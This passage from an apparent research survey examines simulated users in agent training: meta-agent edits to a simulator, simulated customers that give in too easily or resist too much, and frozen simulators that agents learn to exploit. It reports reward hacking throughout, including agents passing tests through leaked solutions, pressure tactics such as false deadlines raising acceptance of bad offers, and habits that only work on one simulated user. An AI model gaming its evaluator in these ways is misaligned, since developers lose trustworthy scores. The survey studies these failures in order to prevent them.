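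The question rate is a useful warning sign, but it would make a poor target. Bao and colleagues told an agent that the customer's replies might be incomplete, which made it ask five times as often after a reply with missing information. The instruction raised the agent's success by only 1.9 points before reinforcement learning and lowered it by 1.2 points after. In EAU's log, raising the number of required questions from one to two had no measurable effect, and raising it to three was harmful. The drop to 26% matters because the agent was getting more facts without asking, and a real collaborator may not offer them.

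### A leak and a deadlock

Another edit raised the number of facts per reply from one to three. The symbolic user then disclosed the reference solution in replies of 837 characters. If the user gives away the solution, the agent can pass the tests without learning which questions to ask. The meta-agent set the number of facts per reply back to one.

Two other settings did not close the leak, although their names could easily suggest that they did. A cap on the number of facts revealed didn't count facts that the simulated user had already revealed, so the user could repeat them without limit. A filter for facts about the "shape" of the function's result covered 8% of all facts, but the leak came from facts about what the function returns, a separate category that made up 18%.

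A fault in the question counter had the opposite effect. The environment required a minimum number of questions, but the counter skipped turns in which the agent both asked a question and gave an answer. This deadlocked 41% of the episodes. An agent in a deadlocked episode may have asked enough questions and still be unable to continue, so its low score is weak evidence of its ability. According to the log, the code was repaired.

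A deadlock like this is probably easier to notice than a leak, because it lowers the score and gives developers a reason to look for a problem. A leak can raise the score, so developers may mistake it for progress. The meta-agent found both by reading transcripts as well as scores.

Some side effects may also appear too late for the meta-agent to notice, since it checked the results of an edit over the next ten training steps. When it changed a setting meant to make the agent's choices more random, the randomness of individual words rose by 50%, but the variety of the agent's behaviour fell after the ten steps had ended. An easier user could have a similar delayed effect, since an agent may need many more conversations to lose the habit of asking questions.

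The log covers 15 changes of settings over two runs. Two of the changes did measurable harm, and the meta-agent later withdrew three of its explanations for changes in the score. Cai and colleagues warn that the reported score changes are "not controlled estimates" of how much each edit contributed to the final result. The agent kept learning while the settings changed, so a rise in the score after an edit could also come from ordinary training or an earlier edit. The log is better evidence for the leak and the deadlock, because those are visible in the transcripts and the code.

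Mistakes in a simulated user are easier to correct when they come from edited rules than from trained weights. If the user talks too much because a rule allows three facts per reply, a person can see the cause and change the number back, whereas a trained user that has become too forthcoming has no single setting to correct.

### The final scores

Cai and colleagues tested the finished agents with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. The test tasks, conversation limits and scoring rules stayed fixed, and the meta-agent never received the results. An easier training user therefore couldn't directly raise the final score, but an agent could still benefit from a trick that also worked on GPT-4o-mini.

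With EAU, an agent based on the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B fully solved 60.0% of the ColBench tasks. The same reinforcement learning without a meta-agent reached 20.0%, and InfoPO, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, reached 43.9%. EAU's average score over ColBench and UserGym, a collection of other interactive tasks, was 0.627, 15% higher than InfoPO's 0.545. The gains were smaller on τ²-bench, where EAU averaged 21.5% and ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 18.5%. On the τ²-bench retail tasks, EAU scored 18.1%, below InfoPO's 24.4%.

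These comparisons don't control for compute. EAU could use up to five training runs, plus the compute for the meta-agent, and on ColBench it abandoned the first three runs because of serious problems. Part of the benefit may come from having several attempts and fixing problems along the way.

Still, a supervising AI system isn't enough by itself. Cai and colleagues also tried a meta-agent that had only a general instruction to improve the training, with no symbolic user and no guidance on editing during a run. The agent trained this way solved 20.7% of the ColBench tasks. They removed the symbolic user and the guidance together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

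### Making the user harder

EAU allows harder settings once the agent is doing well, to keep practice challenging. Bao and colleagues tested a similar idea under more controlled conditions by replacing some of the simulated user's sentences with a marker for inaudible speech before the agent could read them. The user's knowledge and goals stayed the same, so only the amount of information that reached the agent changed.

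Training with incomplete replies didn't make the agent better at handling them. On τ²-bench, the larger of two agents succeeded in 53.9% of conversations after training with complete replies, but in 41.2% when each sentence of the user's replies had a 40% chance of being removed. An agent trained with this loss succeeded in 39.2% of conversations under the same conditions and 47.1% when it could read everything. Gradually increasing the loss from zero to 40% during training didn't improve success with incomplete replies by more than the variation between runs.

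Harder practice helped on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks, once Bao and colleagues also changed how the agent learned from it. At each turn, the agent wrote down what the task required, what was still missing and what its recent tool calls had returned. This let the training program compare turns from different conversations that had reached the same situation, and reward those that led to better outcomes. With 40% of sentences at risk, the smaller agent succeeded 76.8% of the time, compared with 72.0% under ordinary group-relative training.

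## UserLM-R1 and the measurement of how easily simulated users give in

Making a simulated user harder to please gives an agent better practice only if real people are just as hard to please. Several studies from 2026 compare how hard people and language models acting as users are to please in the same conversations. Nobody had rewarded these models for agreeing, so the results show how agreeable they are before such a reward can make them more so. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UserLM-R1*, tried to make a simulated user less agreeable by rewarding it for resisting pressure.

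### People and language models on the same tasks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced τ-bench's simulated user with 451 people from the United States. Each participant read a customer's private goal beside a chat window, played that customer, and answered a survey about the agent. Three separate groups each covered the same 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers also had 31 language models play the customer in these tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

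Their similarity index runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four of them compare behaviour: style, the way the user gives out information, clarification (which includes doubt and pushback), and reactions to errors. The other two compare the agent's success rates and the survey answers. Each behaviour score is itself an average over several measures, such as the share of polite turns. If a measure has the value $M$ for the model and $H$ for people, its score is

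$$100 \cdot \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}.$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%, for example, which gives a score of about 48.

People scored 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compared the three groups with one another. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. UserLM-8B, the predecessor of UserLM-2.0, scored 62.0, although its developers had trained it on real people's messages.

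However, the index doesn't measure agreeableness. More than 40% of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people comes from style, and only about a fifth from clarification and reactions to errors. The formula also gives the same pushback score, 67, to a simulated user that pushes back half as often as people and to one that pushes back twice as often.

The individual findings are more informative. Many of the simulated users were politer than people and wrote longer messages. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a separate comparison on τ-bench, similarly found polite expressions in 39.2% of simulated users' turns and 19.9% of people's. (Politeness isn't agreement, of course. A customer can decline the black lamp politely.)

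Simulated users also tended to give information away early. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human participant typed only a name and postcode, the agent couldn't find the account, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three turns. An agent trained only with simulated customers like this one gets little practice in asking for the information it needs.

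Weak pushback is the behaviour closest to giving in. When the agent looked up the wrong booking in an airline task, the human participant answered with a blunt no and repeated that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, first asked about a trip from New York to Chicago, but then apologised for not knowing the booking number and told the agent to add three bags to a trip between Seattle and Dallas. That looks like an empty acceptance, though confirming it would require checking the customer's private goal. GPT-4o changed course in 19.1% of its turns, compared with 8.4% for people. These rates come from word matching over all turns, including turns where the agent had made no mistake, so they are only a rough measure of how users react to errors.

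The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulated user. It succeeded less often with the four models specially trained to imitate people or play users than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following complicated instructions. A low success rate therefore doesn't show that a simulated user is realistically demanding.

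Asking a model to be more difficult didn't work well either. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back, and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, using polite expressions in 28% of turns instead of 44% (people used them in 11% on these tasks). But it expressed less emotion than before, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The comparison may understate how difficult real customers are. Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations in which a language model judged that the participant had played the role properly and made a reasonable effort to complete the task. This filter could have removed people who lost patience and gave up.

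### Deals worth less than no deal

None of these measures counts how often a user accepts something it should refuse. That is easier to count in a negotiation where each side has a numerical limit. Bergemann and colleagues had five leading models of 2025 bargain over second-hand and retail goods in 15,000 negotiations. In a third of these, as in some in *TERMS-Bench*, no price suited both sides. The researchers told the models not to accept a loss and to calculate what an offer was worth before deciding.

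The models usually obeyed. In negotiations where no good deal existed, buyers accepted a loss in at most 0.4% of cases and sellers in 0% to 2.3%, depending on the model. But these rates are averages over five opponents. GPT-4.1, the seller with the 2.3% rate, accepted a loss in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3, a reasoning model that bargained hard. Since 11.5% divided by five is 2.3%, practically all of its losing deals were with o3. The same is true of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepted a loss in 9.5% of its negotiations with o3 and 1.9% overall.

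How easily a model gives in therefore depends heavily on its conversation partner. A developer who tests a simulated customer with a mild agent may see hardly any empty acceptances at first but many once the agent has learned to pressure the customer.

The wrong reward can make this worse. Bergemann and colleagues' reward didn't distinguish a losing deal from walking away. After reinforcement learning, the smaller of their two trained models accepted more losing deals as a seller. With o3-mini, an opponent it hadn't trained with, the rate was 4.0% before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The last figure represents 26 deals out of 400, so it is uncertain, but the model's rate with its training opponent also rose, from 0.5% to 4.0%. The larger model's rate stayed at or below 0.25% throughout.

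A model can also settle too easily without breaking its limit. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers with a budget at or above the retail price tended to take the first offer below that budget, while buyers with less money bargained harder. The private goal allows these acceptances, but a person spending their own money might have tried for a better price.

### Customers who were free to leave

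Zhou and colleagues told their participants what to want, so none of them could genuinely lose interest in buying. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service to find spouses for their adult children. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment.

Chen took 374 of the conversations, stopped each at up to three points, and had a language model write the customer's next message. A second model classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying. Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Real customers were considering the purchase in 21.9% of cases and simulated ones in 40.1%. Where one parent wrote "busy", the simulated parent asked about the price. The share about to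 buy was 4.3% for both, so the simulated customers seemed too interested but did not agree to pay more often.

The difference between real and simulated customers was largest after a sales pitch. Simulated customers then considered the purchase 75.2% of the time, compared with 45.3% for real customers, including buyers. This difference would make pitching look more effective than it is.

Chen then told the model that it could be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive. Before this instruction, it had overestimated non-buyers' interest by 0.40 and buyers' interest by 0.09 on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). With the instruction, the error for non-buyers fell to 0.10, but the model underestimated buyers' interest by 0.19. Chen concludes that the model had learned to act uninterested but could not identify which customers should be.

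Real customers know whether they want to pay, but the model had only a demographic profile and the conversation so far, which gave it little basis for predicting what a particular customer wanted. Suppose that, after the same opening, half of all customers refuse and half ask about the price. A model that predicted this split perfectly would also refuse half the time, but some of its replies would still look too keen beside those of customers who refused, and others too reluctant beside those of customers who asked about the price. The original version was too keen on average, which is a real fault. The errors that remained after the instruction are roughly what one would expect from a model that has to predict without that information. A private goal stating how much the customer wants the service might reduce them.

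### Some newer models push back more than people

Agreeableness also varies between models. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) selected WildChat conversations in which the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Several models then wrote the user's next message. The table gives the percentage of these replies that disputed what the chatbot said or insisted on the user's position.

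| Who replied | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.5 | 8.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1 | 27.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8 | 25.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0 | 33.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4 | 23.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5 | 7.1 |

All but one of the models pushed back more than people did, though the Claude models replied to only about 200 conversations, so their figures are less certain. GPT-6 Luna pushed back equally often whether the chatbot had agreed or disagreed, because it mostly reacted to whether the chatbot was right. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed that an outside observer would never see anything fall in. The real user repeated the argument, but GPT-6 Luna, playing that user, objected that the argument was wrong.

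A simulated user can therefore be argumentative and still abandon its own position. For example, a model that readily disputes facts may accept a poor offer if nothing in the offer is false. Huang's results depend on a language model that classified the replies, and that model missed about half of the disagreements in a separate set of labelled conversations. The results still show that a developer can't assume a new model will be too agreeable.

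### A customer with a private train of thought

UserLM-R1 comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, and is unrelated to UserLM-2.0 despite the similar name. Zhang and colleagues published it in January 2026, before most of the comparisons above. They argue that simulated users give in because they reply without thinking about what the agent is trying to achieve. Their model plays someone who receives a business call, and it reasons privately before each reply.

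The fixed part of the simulated user's profile covers the person's background, personality, way of speaking and daily routine. The changing part holds memories relevant to the call, a list of main and minor concerns, a plan, and levels of trust, emotion, patience and participation. The model writes the list of concerns on the first turn and keeps it for the rest of the call. Developers can therefore reuse the same person in new situations, but part of the private goal then comes from the simulated user, so there may be no independent limit to check an acceptance against.

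Before each reply, the model works out the agent's goal, goes over its concerns, plans its next step, updates the four levels (which it records itself, like the customer in IB-RL) and adjusts its tone. One example in the paper shows how this can help. A delivery rider needs a new phone screen quickly. The shop quotes 280 yuan for the screen, 50 for labour and 30 for adhesive, all supposedly mandatory. It then adds 40 yuan for a screen protector it describes as free, bringing the total to 400. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model playing the rider, checks that the sum is right and accepts. UserLM-R1-32B lowers its trust and patience by one point each and asks which parts of the 400 yuan are absolutely necessary.

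### Rewards for thinking and resisting

Zhang and colleagues first trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, to imitate conversations that included this private reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning with group-relative advantages and eight replies per group. One reward checks the format. It requires the reasoning and the reply to appear in the right places, deducts points for missing parts of the changing profile, and penalises reasoning that is too short. The other averages scores for several qualities:

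- whether the reply fits the profile and sounds like speech;
- whether the reasoning manages the user's goals sensibly and changes the levels of trust and patience for good reasons;
- whether the reply carries out what the reasoning decided;
- whether the user recognises a trap and takes the initiative, for example with a counter-argument.

None of these depends directly on whether the call ends in a deal, and the last gives the simulated user an incentive to find traps and fight back. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) uses a similar method for simulated therapy clients, which also tend to comply too readily. It trains their reasoning so that they resist as difficult clients do.

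### Eleven kinds of pressure

To test how well the simulated user resists persuasion, Zhang and colleagues built 220 conversations, 20 for each of 11 tactics. In some, the agent hides costs, pushes unnecessary upgrades, or falsely calls extras compulsory. In others, it makes vague promises, sets false deadlines, cites invented authorities, or adds conditions after seeming to agree. In the rest, it uses wrong personal details, suddenly turns cold, abruptly changes the subject, or stalls. GPT-4o wrote the conversations and human experts corrected them. The simulated user has to reply at the point where the agent uses the tactic, and GPT-4o scores the reply.

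The paper's appendix defines the score labeled "Rob." as robotic tone, meaning how much a reply sounds like an AI assistant because it is too formal or stiffly polite. Lower is better. The label is easy to misread as robustness, but the score does not measure whether the user gave in. The game-theoretic strategy score measures resistance. It is higher when the user spots the trap and puts the agent on the defensive by asking questions, exposing contradictions or setting conditions.

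The table gives both scores and a third score for how well the user pursued its goals in 120 ordinary conversations. From the second row to the fifth, each row adds one step to the row before.

| Simulated user | Robotic tone (lower is better) | Strategy | Goal progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 86.4 | 38.3 | 34.2 |
| With reasoning | 31.4 | 48.7 | 37.9 |
| With the structured reasoning steps | 27.7 | 53.5 | 38.0 |
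| After imitation | 19.5 | 56.9 | 39.4 |
| After reinforcement learning (UserLM-R1-8B) | 14.1 | 60.0 | 46.0 |
| UserLM-R1-32B | 4.5 | 74.5 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.1 | 57.2 | 46.9 |

DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model without this training, sounds slightly less robotic than UserLM-R1-32B but resists much less. In one conversation, the agent plays a saleswoman and DeepSeek-R1 plays a customer who works in online retail. The agent offers a year of software for 99 yuan instead of 999, with two places left and a midnight deadline. DeepSeek-R1 writes in its private reasoning that the sales pitch is "way too obvious", but tries to reserve a place anyway. Better reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee that a simulated user will be firmer.

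### What the training adds

For the smaller model, switching on reasoning accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement in tone and nearly half of the improvement in strategy. The structured steps, which require no training, account for another fifth of the improvement in strategy, and imitation and reinforcement learning together account for the remaining 30%, or 6.5 points. A developer could therefore get most of the extra resistance without further training, by having the model reason through the structured steps before it replies.

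Reinforcement learning matters more over a whole conversation, where it raised goal progress by 6.5 points, more than all the earlier steps combined. The larger model also seems to benefit more from the complete method. Reasoning alone raised Qwen3-32B's strategy score from 43.0 to 52.9, and the structured steps and training then raised it to 74.5. Zhang and colleagues don't break down that second increase, so it isn't clear how much came from reinforcement learning.

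Some of the gain may reflect bias in the scoring. The strategy score rewards nearly the same behaviour as the training reward, and GPT-4o, which acted as judge, had helped write the profiles and traps. Three human evaluators also compared the models' replies to the traps. They preferred UserLM-R1-32B to DeepSeek-R1 in 168 cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 42, with 20 ties. (These add up to 230, although the test has only 220 conversations.) Against the version without reinforcement learning, UserLM-R1-32B won 67 times, lost 42 times and tied 111 times, which suggests that reinforcement learning had a real but fairly modest effect.

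In ordinary conversations, the evaluators preferred UserLM-R1-32B 44 times and DeepSeek-R1 48 times, with 28 ties. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that their model consistently outperforms DeepSeek-R1. UserLM-R1-32B also scored lower, at 46.1 against 58.8, on a measure that includes how efficiently the simulated user conducts the call and whether it hangs up at the right time.

### When resisting becomes the shortcut

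A simulated user rewarded for resisting could learn to refuse everything, and Zhang and colleagues don't test for this. All 220 conversations in their resistance test contain a trap, so a user that answered every offer with a clever objection could score very well. They also score ordinary conversations, but none of those scores measures how often the user refuses a reasonable offer.

Suppose that a fraction $t$ of offers are traps, and that a user refuses traps with probability $d$ and reasonable offers with probability $f$. It then makes the right decision with probability

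$$t\,d + (1-t)(1-f).$$

A test containing only traps measures only $d$, the share of traps that the user refuses. A user that refuses everything scores 100% on it, while one that refuses 70% of traps and 5% of reasonable offers scores 70%. But if one offer in ten is a trap, the user that refuses everything responds correctly to only 10% of offers, and the other responds correctly to 92.5%.

The reward could encourage the same mistake. If it averages four scores equally, a plain acceptance of a fair offer might get 0.9 on three of them but only 0.2 on strategy, because there is no trap to expose. Its average would be 0.725, less than that of a suspicious counter-question that gets 0.8 on all four. Whether this happens depends on how the judge scores a sensible acceptance, and Zhang and colleagues don't publish the judge's instructions.

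Two of the paper's own examples suggest the risk is real. In one, a caller from a hospital union wants to post a nurse's benefits to her home, as she has asked, but gets her workplace and length of service wrong. UserLM-R1-32B, playing the nurse, corrects both errors, says it will check the information itself and ends the call. In its private reasoning, it attributes the errors to carelessness rather than fraud. Three other models correct the same errors without ending the call. The nurse has just finished a night shift, so her impatience is believable, but she may not get her benefits because she ended the call.

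The other is the software offer, where Zhang and colleagues count every acceptance as a failure. But the customer has said she often stays up all night making the reports the software would produce, and her profile describes her as impulsive about bargains. Nothing in the profile rules out spending 99 yuan, so she may have a real reason to accept, even if the deadline is a sales trick.

Training can make a model hold out too much. After Bergemann and colleagues trained their larger model to imitate patient bargaining, it closed 49.3% of its sales to GPT-4.1, down from 97.3%, although each negotiation had a price that suited both sides. Models without this training sometimes hold out too much as well. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, some buyers kept demanding a lower price after the seller had named its minimum, until the negotiation failed.

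A fairer test would pair each trap with a reasonable offer that looks similar. The phone shop could quote 400 yuan for a repair that really needs the labour and the adhesive, and the rider should then accept. Zhang and colleagues report that retail and hiring agents trained with UserLM-R1 performed better than agents trained with DeepSeek-R1, particularly with assertive customers and exacting job candidates. As with IB-RL, this result makes a complete collapse unlikely, but UserLM-R1 could still refuse too often.

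## Frozen simulated users and the agents that exploit them

If developers freeze a simulated user before they train an agent, the simulated user can't learn new shortcuts from reward, such as agreeing at once or hanging up early. But it also keeps every weakness it already has, such as refusing too often or too rarely, and the agent has thousands of conversations in which to find one.

A frozen simulated user's behaviour can still change during training, because its replies depend on what the agent writes. Suppose a simulated customer normally accepts 5% of bad offers, but 60% when the agent mentions a deadline. If the agent mentions one in 2% of conversations, the customer accepts about 6% of bad offers overall. If training rewards accepted offers, the agent will learn to mention deadlines more often. Once it does so in 90% of conversations, the customer accepts 54.5% of bad offers. A developer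 who saw only the acceptance rate might conclude that the customer had learned to give in, although its weights had not changed.

### A partner that usually agreed

This problem is older than today's language models. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examined the method that Lewis and colleagues used for Deal or No Deal. A small model first learns to imitate human negotiations. One copy then keeps learning by negotiating against a frozen copy. About 80% of the human negotiations end in agreement, and Chawla and colleagues argue that the frozen copy therefore tends to agree however bad the deal is.

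In one of their examples, the two sides divide two books, a hat and three balls. The hat is worth 7 points to the frozen copy, each ball is worth 1, and the books are worth nothing. The agent asks for the hat and all three balls, and the frozen copy accepts. The copy is left with the two books and scores 0 out of 10, the same as with no deal, while the agent scores 8. No reward had encouraged this empty acceptance. The frozen copy had presumably learned that negotiations end in "deal" without learning what makes a deal worth accepting.

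An agent that trains with such a partner has little reason to compromise. To see whether a tougher partner would help, Chawla and colleagues trained agents with three different frozen partners and had each agent negotiate with about 100 people. The table shows the results for agents rewarded only for their own points.

| Frozen partner in training | Agent's points with people | People's points | Ended without a deal |
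|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates people | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Rewarded for equal shares | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Rewarded for its own points | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |

The toughest partner was an agent that had learned to hold out by training with the imitating copy. Both sides earned nothing if they reached 20 messages without a deal, so an agent trained with this partner had to learn to compromise. When that agent then negotiated with people, it failed to reach a deal about half as often as the standard agent did. The people it negotiated with gained most from this. The differences between the agents' own scores were not statistically significant.

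An agent's score with its training partner poorly predicted its score with people. The agent trained with the fair-minded partner averaged 8.36 points with that partner and 5.20 with people, while the agent trained with the tough partner averaged 5.68 with that partner and 5.90 with people. When the standard agent negotiated with a copy of itself, it averaged only 1.07 points because both sides kept repeating their demands until they reached the message limit.

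Chawla and colleagues also tried a reward that deducted points from the agent when the two sides' scores were unequal. Agents given this reward failed to reach a deal with people only 5% to 6% of the time, whichever partner they had trained with. A partner that agrees too readily therefore does the most harm when the agent's reward favors exploiting it.

### When the simulated user knows the answer

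Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, describe a similar weakness in language models prompted to play the user. They report that these simulated users tend to accept wrong answers or give away the right ones too early.

They trained an agent on two tasks, helping a simulated student solve a mathematics problem and helping a simulated writer revise a document towards a finished version that the agent can't see. The simulated user has the correct answer or the finished document in its prompt, along with instructions to be vague at first and not to copy from it. After at most seven exchanges, the agent gets a reward. In mathematics, this is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In editing, it is the BLEU score, which measures how closely the wording matches the finished version.

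Wang and colleagues argue that agents learn to exploit agreeable users by giving confident but wrong answers. This doesn't quite fit their reward, which compares the agent's final answer with the correct one. The agent gets no reward when a simulated student accepts a wrong answer, and the student may end the conversation before the agent can correct its mistake. A student that leaks the correct answer helps the agent much more, because the agent can repeat it. If the agent did learn a shortcut in these experiments, it more likely learned to draw out the answer than to win agreement.

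Their remedy, Calibrated Interactive RL, first trains the simulated user to imitate the users in existing conversations, 1,860 about mathematics and 16,028 about editing. They then freeze the simulated user and train the agent with it, using group-relative advantages and 32 conversations per group. The table compares the resulting agent with three others, all based on Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model.

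| Agent | Editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.2 | 82.3 |
| Trained on fixed transcripts | 33.8 | 85.0 |
| Trained with the prompted user | 26.1 | 89.3 |
| Trained with the calibrated user | 34.6 | 91.5 |

Training with the prompted user made the agent worse at editing, and its output grew from about 2,500 to 4,000 tokens. An agent that relied on leaked answers would also do badly with a user that leaked less. But Wang and colleagues don't report how often the prompted user leaked answers or accepted wrong ones, or how the agent scored with that user after training. The agent may simply have become long-winded, which would lower its score with any user. In mathematics, training with the prompted user improved the agent. Training with the calibrated user improved it by 2.2 points more, but that difference is smaller than the variation between training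 runs.

The calibrated user imitated conversations in which Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, played the user, although Wang and colleagues describe calibration as matching human behaviour. Qwen3-235B also played the user in the final test. This gave the agent trained with the calibrated user an advantage, which may account for some of its lead in editing. Testing the agent with a different model or with people as the user would show how much.

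### How a simulated user's errors add up

Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far an agent's score with a simulated user can differ from its score with real ones. Let $\delta_i$ be the simulated user's error at turn $i$. To calculate it, take every possible reply and find the difference between the probability that a real user gives it and the probability that the simulated user does. Add up these differences, ignoring their signs, and average the total over the situations that the agent reaches with real users. The error is 0 if the two behave identically and 2 if they never give the same reply. For a conversation of $H$ turns with a reward of at most $R_{\max}$ at each turn,

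$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i.$$

In the proof, the gap between the real and simulated conversations after each turn is at most the gap before the turn plus the error from that turn. An error in the first turn can therefore affect the reward at all $H$ turns, while an error in the last turn can affect only the reward at that turn. If the error is the same at every turn, the limit is $28\,\delta R_{\max}$ for seven turns and $105\,\delta R_{\max}$ for fourteen, so doubling the length of the conversation nearly quadruples the limit.

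In their own experiments, however, the agent gets a reward only at the end. The same proof then gives every error a weight of 1:

$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \delta_i.$$

This limit is $7\,\delta R_{\max}$ for seven turns and $14\,\delta R_{\max}$ for fourteen, so it grows only in proportion to the number of turns. Wang and colleagues' warning about quadratic growth is more relevant to agents that earn rewards throughout a conversation. Both formulas are upper limits, so the actual gap can be much smaller.

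For an agent that exploits its simulated user, it matters more that $\delta_i$ depends on the agent. Take the simulated customer who gives in to deadlines, and suppose that real customers accept the bad offer 5% of the time whether or not the agent mentions a deadline. When the agent mentions one, the simulated customer's probability of accepting is 55 points too high and its probability of refusing is 55 points too low, which adds up to an error of 1.1. Training raises the share of conversations in which the agent mentions a deadline from 2% to 90%, so the average error rises from 0.022 to 0.99. A developer who measured the simulated customer's realism before training would have found almost no error.

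Calibration has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated user trained by imitation may behave badly in situations its training data don't cover, and that an agent still learning can lead it into them. They suggest training the simulated user with a realism reward as a next step, which would bring back the risk that it learns to game that reward.

### The same user at two temperatures

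*LOGIGEN* provides better evidence that an agent can exploit a frozen user, because its researchers at Baidu and Tsinghua University tested the same agents with a familiar and an unfamiliar user. They trained two agents from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. DeepSeek V3.2 played the user for both, and only its temperature differed.

Temperature controls how random a language model's choice of words is. If a model would choose word $i$ with probability $p_i$ at a temperature of 1, then at temperature $T$ it chooses that word with probability

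$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose only two words are possible, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. At a temperature of 0.1, the likelier word has a probability of 98.3%. In a group of eight conversations, the agent sees the less likely word at least once about 98% of the time at a temperature of 1, but only 13% of the time at 0.1. A low temperature therefore produces the kind of narrow, predictable user that leads to simulator collapse.

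The agent trained with the low-temperature user earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner. But when GPT-4.1 played the user, this agent's score on τ²-bench retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Its score stayed high when DeepSeek V3.2 played the user. The agent trained with the user at a temperature of 1.0 earned lower training rewards, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the other agent's.

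The agent's score fell with GPT-4.1 but not with DeepSeek, which suggests that it had learned habits that worked only with DeepSeek. If it had become worse at the tasks themselves, its score should have fallen with both users. The agent can't have earned reward by persuading the user to declare success, because a program sets the reward by comparing the final database with the correct one. The researchers suggest that the agent may have learned phrases that drew extra hints from the simulated user, though they don't publish examples. The agent may also have learned to interpret the way DeepSeek describes a request, which would hurt it with GPT-4.1 even if DeepSeek never gave extra hints.

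Raising the temperature is an easy precaution, but it only varies the output among responses the model was already likely to write. A simulated customer that accepts a bad offer with a probability of 99.9% will still hardly ever refuse at a temperature of 1. *LOGIGEN* also recommends using several different models as users, varying their characters, and including users who make mistakes or interrupt.

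### Judging simulated users by the agents they produce

Suh and colleagues asked how people liked the agents that trained with a simulated user, rather than how human the simulated user sounded. Their comparison between SFTUser-14B, which had learned from real people's messages, and a prompted user is unusually well controlled because everything else stayed the same. Both simulated users came from the same 14-billion-parameter model, and both agents came from the same 3-billion-parameter model. The same two language models judged the agents' conversations.

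The 283 participants wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an agent's help. At each turn, they saw replies from two agents side by side and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. As already described, people preferred the agent trained with SFTUser-14B to the untrained agent, but not the one trained with the prompted user. In a direct comparison, they preferred the first to the second 57.3% of the time. (Since both agents continued from the reply the person had picked, the study compares individual replies in a shared conversation. It doesn't show how each agent would have managed a whole conversation alone.)

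There was little sign of this difference in the training rewards. Suh and colleagues tested each agent with several simulated users, and the table shows how much each agent improved on the untrained agent's score with the same user. The judges' scores here run from 0 to 100. The held-out user learned from messages that people sent to different chatbots in a later period.

| User in the test | Agent trained with the prompted user | Agent trained with SFTUser-14B |
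|---|---|---|
| Prompted user | +20.0 | +20.2 |
| SFTUser-14B | +12.0 | +21.6 |
| Held-out user | +11.9 | +21.7 |

Each agent gained at least 20 points with the simulated user it trained with. With the held-out user, the agent trained with the prompted user kept only about 60% of its gain, while the agent trained with SFTUser-14B kept all of its gain. The agent trained with SFTUser-14B also did as well with the prompted user as the agent that had trained with that user. The held-out result alone would be a generous test, because the held-out user resembles SFTUser-14B, but the prompted user does not resemble it.

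Exploitation may not account for all of the lost 40%. An agent trained only with clear, cooperative users would also struggle with vague ones, even if it had never learned to exploit its simulated user. Suh and colleagues found that the gap between agents grew later in the conversation when SFTUser-14B played the user, but stayed flat with a prompted user. This pattern would be expected if the first agent was unprepared for difficult follow-up questions, but it also fits errors accumulating over turns.

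The results also varied by task. On WildBench, a set of tasks from real conversations with chatbots, the agent trained with SFTUser-14B had its largest advantages in creative writing, role play and editing, but there was no significant difference in mathematics and coding. Success in mathematics depends mostly on the agent's own ability, while a story has to suit the person who asked for it, and an agent can learn wrong assumptions about that person.

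Making the prompted user more realistic helped only partly. On WildBench, the agent trained with the basic prompted user beat the untrained agent in 55.4% of comparisons. This win rate rose to 59.9% when training conversations opened with a real person's message, and to 61.3% when the prompt also described a character. The agent trained with SFTUser-14B won 68.4%. Using a larger prompted model brought no significant improvement, but using a 32-billion-parameter SFTUser raised the win rate to 75.0%.

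### Training the user first and freezing it afterwards

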